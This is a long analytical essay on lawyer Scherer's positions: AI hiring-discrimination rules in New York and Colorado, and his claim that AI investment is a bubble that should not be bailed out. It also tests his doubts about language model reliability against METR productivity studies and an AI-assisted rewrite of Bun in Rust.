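Scherer's claim is too broad. Software can do better than managers in high-turnover service work, where an employer can at least count how long people stay. That fits his rule about measurement, but the rule applies to many more jobs than typing. For lawyers, managers or teachers, these studies don't settle the question, and his warnings about scale and careless supervision still apply.

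### Notice, lawsuits and co-enforcement

Scherer pointed out in the interview that employers in the United States can legally choose employees by pulling names out of a hat. They can't legally discriminate, but an applicant who doesn't know that software was involved has little chance of discovering that it discriminated. Scherer has more faith in disclosure about decisions than in disclosure about surveillance, because disclosure about decisions can help enforce the existing law against discrimination.

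Scherer wants employers to go beyond a one-line warning and tell people what decision the software is helping to make, what information it uses and how, what output it produces, and how much that output affects the decision. A rejected applicant with a disability could then learn, for instance, that the software had scored her speech in a video interview, and ask for an accommodation or consult a lawyer.

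Companies will withhold all this unless withholding it is riskier than disclosing it. Scherer's preferred remedy is a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue. Government agencies usually lack the staff to enforce such laws alone, and he thinks legislators often underfund them deliberately. He also favours co-enforcement, in which an agency works with workers and their advocates, who look for violations and report them. This resembles the crowdsourced oversight he had suggested in Atlanta, but it relies on people with a direct stake in the outcome. His bossware report had already proposed a confidential complaint system for workers who were afraid to speak openly.

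New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to commission bias audits of some hiring tools and publish the results, but there has been little enforcement. CDT had warned the city council in 2021 that the draft didn't define an audit clearly enough (*CDT's Spotlight on Workers' Rights*, 2021). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

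### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was much broader. It covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. An employer that screened résumés with AI would have had to assess the system for discrimination, run a risk management programme, and tell applicants about the software. A rejected applicant could have learned the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed to a human. The law also required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. Only the state attorney general could enforce it.

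Technology companies urged Polis to veto it. He signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. He was concerned, among other things, that it could penalise unintentional discrimination. Littler, Scherer's former firm, took the employers' side. Its article *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden* called the duty to look for unequal effects across a long list of protected groups onerous, and warned that the right to appeal could discourage employers from using AI at all. An opponent's column in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), complained that businesses couldn't tell whom the law covered and cited an estimate that it put 30,000 jobs at risk. The law never took effect, so that estimate can't be checked against actual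 job losses.

Scherer thought the burden was small. Developers already had most of the required information and routinely gave it to their business customers, he told Pondering AI, and federal law already prohibited most of the discrimination that employers would have to test for. He complained that the law required too little. Michigan Public's *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024) quotes him on the law's lack of a right to sue and on unions' fears that it did not have "enough teeth" to change what companies do.

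He then joined the 26-member task force that Colorado set up to suggest revisions. In December 2024 he and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports presented the public interest groups' case. The coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, contain the most detailed version of their argument. Business groups wanted the law to cover AI only when it was the "controlling factor" in a decision. The coalition replied that employers would say a manager made the final decision, as they could in New York. An employer that decided its tool was exempt would disclose nothing, so no outsider would know there was a decision to challenge.

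The coalition also wanted to replace the duty of care with a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. Discrimination law doesn't normally excuse an employer for having been careful. Scherer's own AIDA had used a negligence standard for certified systems, but only after a federal agency had inspected them. Colorado had no such inspection.

The hardest objection for Scherer came from Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce the law. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, said the duties on organisations using AI would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He wanted to put the duty to assess AI systems on developers, who understand their products better than a small employer does. His proposal is sensible, but a developer can't test how every customer will use its software. Weiser's worry about his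 department's capacity is also a reason to let workers bring their own cases, as Scherer wanted.

The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force settled very little. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) records firm disagreement among members over which systems to cover, the duty of care, trade secrets and the exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

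The new law removes the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. It states that existing discrimination law applies to automated decisions, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. It keeps much of the required disclosure. Employers must tell applicants beforehand that software will materially influence the decision and where they can learn more. Rejected applicants must receive a plain description of the software's role within 30 days, and can ask for the personal data it used and for a meaningful human review. According to LexBlog, applicants can correct a factual error, such as a wrong employment date, but not a score or prediction. Employers must keep records for three years. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

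Travis Hall, CDT's state director, told the Miami Herald that the bill shifted the burden from companies to individuals, who would have to object after a decision had gone against them. Colorado Newsline reported that Senator Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 law and sponsored its replacement, said, "This bill is whittled down to no testing, no requirements." He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending on AI policy (Woodruff, 2026, *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*).

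Colorado has therefore adopted part of Scherer's programme without the enforcement he thought it needed. A worker who learns from a notice that software rejected her may still be able to sue under ordinary discrimination law. If the employer never sends the notice, she can't sue over the omission and may never learn that software was involved.

In September 2025, the California legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", a bill written specifically for workers by Senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote SB 813. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions, and prohibited them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and its restrictions too broad.

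## The Open Markets Institute and the argument that AI is a bubble

Scherer moved from CDT to the Open Markets Institute between the Colorado negotiations of December 2024 and 13 May 2026, when the Open Markets Institute (2026) published a report he had written as a fellow. He had probably arrived by 5 March, since the report's notes cite web pages he visited that day. The institute has since called him a senior fellow. It campaigns against monopolies, and the Open Markets Institute (2020) describes corporate concentration as a threat to democracy, individual liberty and national security.

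In an interview with The Capitol Forum (*Transcript of Conference Call*, 2026), Scherer explained why he had moved. At CDT he kept running into "astroturfed" campaigns, in which companies disguise their lobbying as a popular movement. He thought these campaigns had misled policymakers into accepting the industry's account of AI.

According to his Open Markets Institute profile, Scherer's fellowship is about how the government should respond when the AI bubble bursts. He argues that investors have put far too much money into AI and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue the companies. *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, his May 2026 essay for the Law and Political Economy Project's blog, argues that the technology is much less capable than most policymakers believe. The financial argument is the stronger of the two, and it can be right even if he is wrong about the technology.

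### The signs of a bubble

Scherer makes the financial argument at length in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. He relies on *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), a history by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who identify four conditions that encourage bubbles: investors are uncertain how a technology will make money, they can buy into "pure-play" companies that work only on that technology, many investors are novices, and they have heard a powerful story that makes the technology's success seem inevitable.

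AI meets all four conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and the data centre company CoreWeave are pure plays, and nobody knows how large their profits will be. Scherer's best example of naive investing is Allbirds, a maker of eco-friendly shoes whose shares rose 600 percent after it announced a move into AI computing and began calling itself NewBird AI. An example of the story is the prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, in early 2026 that AI would fully automate most professional office tasks within 12 to 18 months.

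These conditions make speculation likely, but they can't show that prices are too high, because a technology that later earned as much as investors hoped might also have met all four in its early years.

Scherer also points to the stock market's dependence on a few companies. On 5 March 2026, eight American technology companies were worth $22 trillion, or 36 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At the peak of the dot-com boom, the top eight made up 15 percent. Listed American shares were worth more than 210 percent of the country's annual output, compared with 150 percent at the dot-com peak. Including private companies raises the 2026 figure to 354 percent. Scherer told the Capitol Forum that such concentration in one sector was unprecedented, but according to a note in his own report, transport companies, mainly railways, made up about two-thirds of the market from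 roughly 1860 to 1880.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to spend $770 billion on data centres and related equipment in 2026. Scherer writes that they earned an estimated $25 billion from AI in 2025, "just 4%" of the planned spending. The share is closer to 3 percent, and his figure better fits a spending estimate of $600 billion. He also compares one year's revenue with the next year's spending, which exaggerates the gap when both are growing quickly. The gap is still enormous within 2025 alone, when $25 billion was about 6 percent of the $410 billion that his essay says the large technology companies spent.

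Much of the money goes on chips, which makes this boom riskier than earlier ones. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, so when companies went bankrupt after the dot-com boom, their successors could still use the cable. AI chips may be obsolete in a few years. If a late permit or a missing part delays a data centre, its chips can lose much of their value before anyone switches them on.

The chips' short life also affects reported profits, because a company spreads the cost of equipment over its expected years of use. Chips that cost $60 billion add $10 billion a year to expenses over six years, but $20 billion a year over three. Scherer accuses companies of assuming five or six years while replacing their chips every two or three. The investor Michael Burry estimates that this will hide $176 billion of expenses over three years. But Scherer told the Capitol Forum that a generation of chips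 might stay productive for "maybe up to five or six" years, as the companies assume, so their accounting is weaker evidence of deception than his report suggests.

Until autumn 2025, technology companies paid for most of the AI boom from the profits of their older businesses. Since then they have borrowed heavily. *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, an op-ed Scherer co-wrote for The Boston Globe, cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that five technology giants owe $3 trillion. About $1.65 trillion of this doesn't appear on their balance sheets. Meta, for example, helped raise $30 billion for one data centre through a separate company that holds the debt.

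The op-ed points out that $3 trillion is more than the market for subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit, at its peak in 2007. That market was worth $1.3 trillion, or $2.1 trillion in today's money. The size comparison is correct, but it is misleading about risk because many subprime borrowers had little income, whereas Microsoft and Alphabet make large profits from other products. CoreWeave is more likely to default because it has no older business to fall back on.

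### Why Scherer opposes a bailout

Scherer thinks the industry has already begun to ask for help. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then backed down after a public outcry. Weeks later David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession".

Scherer uses the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. In an overt bailout, the government openly gives failing companies money, loans or guarantees, as Congress did for the banks in 2008. In a covert one, it cuts their taxes or suspends a rule. Airlines have had both kinds. Congress gave them $15 billion after the September 2001 attacks, and when they still didn't recover, regulators let them merge, which left passengers with fewer choices. Scherer suspects that AI companies now want covert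 help, for instance through military spending on data centres that are losing value.

Scherer rejects the usual argument for a rescue, that a company's collapse would hurt everyone else, because technology companies aren't banks. When a large bank goes bankrupt, its customers can lose access to the money they need for wages and bills, and other banks may fail in turn. Nvidia doesn't hold people's savings, and a technology company can use Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it restructures its debts. A rescue wouldn't protect many jobs either, since Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors did in 2008.

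He also rejects the argument that the United States must support the industry to beat China. He accepts that some kinds of AI, such as computer vision, have real military uses, but most of the money is going into chatbots and other generative AI.

However, Scherer also predicts a crisis that could be worse than 2008. Private lenders, insurers and pension funds have helped to pay for the data centres and could fail if the borrowers go bankrupt, even though the borrowers hold no deposits. Scherer would protect the financial system directly through "speed bankruptcy", in which an insolvent lender would pass immediately from its shareholders to its creditors and stay open. Economists of different political views have supported this idea. He would spend public money on people such as pensioners and electricity customers, whose utilities have borrowed to build power supplies for data centres.

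This is a better use of the money than rescuing Nvidia's shareholders. But speed bankruptcy is still a proposal, and Scherer concedes that the existing law on failing financial institutions has weakened. If a panic came before Congress passed something better, policymakers might find it hard to avoid a bailout.

Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School fears a similar crash. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, he wants federally funded research centres to buy bankrupt data centres and offer a public cloud computing service. The plan seems compatible with Scherer's position if the government pays low bankruptcy-sale prices. If it paid more, or bought before the owners went bankrupt, the purchase would be a covert bailout.

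### What language models can do

A language model predicts one small piece of text after another, and Scherer argues that nothing in this process distinguishes true statements from false ones. He calls the models "bullshit machines", a term from the scientists Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to truth. Scherer concludes that errors are intrinsic to these models and that no refinement will remove them. In his view, AI agents are only language models connected to each other or to other software, and they often amplify errors instead of catching them.

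He therefore doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment. Automation eliminates jobs when each worker can produce more, and he sees no such gain in productivity, either in national statistics or in most companies. He attributes many supposed AI layoffs to "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Scherer criticises Senator Bernie Sanders, an opponent of the AI industry, for accepting its story. Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years, but his staff got the number by asking ChatGPT to analyse job descriptions. Scherer rightly says this is a poor way to forecast unemployment.

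He also objects to Sanders's meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and notes that the billionaire Peter Thiel funded Yudkowsky's think tank. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't reliably control the goals of the systems they train, so a system far more capable than people might pursue goals that are fatal to us. Thiel's funding has no bearing on whether this claim about future systems is true.

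In 2016 Scherer left open the possibility of such a catastrophe. He now calls fears of extinction speculative and writes that there is no evidence that superintelligence is attainable "or even a coherent concept". Much of his case rests on the unreliability of language models, and that part has become less convincing since he wrote it.

His most striking evidence is a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Fortune reported that 16 experienced programmers took part. They worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown was probably real for these programmers using early 2025 tools.

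But METR had published newer results before Scherer cited this one in May 2026. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original programmers now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4 percent less. Both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

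In a survey METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This is weak evidence, because the 2025 experiment showed that people judge their own gains poorly.

Better evidence comes from a project that began on 4 May, the same month as Scherer's essay. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner thought a small team would have needed a year to translate it, but Claude took 11 days. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, and at first they kept undoing each other's work. Two more copies were told to find mistakes in each piece of code, and they caught serious bugs in code that looked plausible. Sumner also had Bun's existing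 tests, which make about a million checks.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. But Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June and that barely anyone noticed. This contradicts what Scherer wrote about agents. One model may make many errors, but other models and ordinary tests can catch enough of them to produce reliable software.

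Scherer was therefore wrong that language models can't do reliable work, and his evidence that they slow programmers down is out of date. His argument about jobs is stronger, because few occupations have anything like Bun's million checks, and a gain on one task may take years to affect the whole economy. This evidence doesn't prove that AI will replace 97 million workers or that Yudkowsky is right, but Scherer can't dismiss either fear by arguing that the technology doesn't work.

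### Useful technology and bad investments

The financial argument can hold even if AI is useful, because a useful technology can still lose its investors a great deal of money. Scherer cites the American railways, which transformed transport. In the 1870s investors built far more track than anyone could then use, and the crash led to what he calls the longest depression in the country's history.

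Lenders need to be repaid on time. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion for chips that last five years and must repay the loan when they wear out. It has to earn an average of $20 billion a year after running costs, plus interest. If customers arrive slowly and it earns only $10 billion a year, it will be at least $50 billion short when the loan falls due, even if demand is booming by the sixth year. Scherer expects many data centre loans to fall due around 2029 and 2030.

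Low prices could have the same effect. Willison says translating Bun cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, for work that might have taken a team a year. At that price, most of the benefit goes to the customer. If competition drives prices lower, AI could be very useful while the companies that built it struggle to pay their debts.

Revenue has grown much faster than Scherer's report led readers to expect. He gave OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13 billion and doubted that all of it came from AI services. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, and Scherer warns that a company can choose an unusually good month. *The State of the AI Economy*, by the research group Exponential View,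 estimates generative AI revenue at $110 billion in 2025 and forecasts about $175 billion for 2026. Even allowing for Scherer's warning about annualised figures, the industry no longer has "little in revenues", the phrase used in a heading in his report.

But revenue is not profit, and OpenAI alone plans to spend an average of $120 billion a year on infrastructure and equipment until 2030. At a rate of 5 percent, interest on the $3 trillion in the Nikkei Asia estimate would cost $150 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the five companies that owe this money have plenty of other income. Still, investors are counting on several more years of very fast growth. A bubble is plausible, though these figures don't prove it.

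OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. As listed companies, they would have to publish regular accounts, which would answer some of Scherer's questions about their finances. Many more ordinary savers would lose money if he were right.
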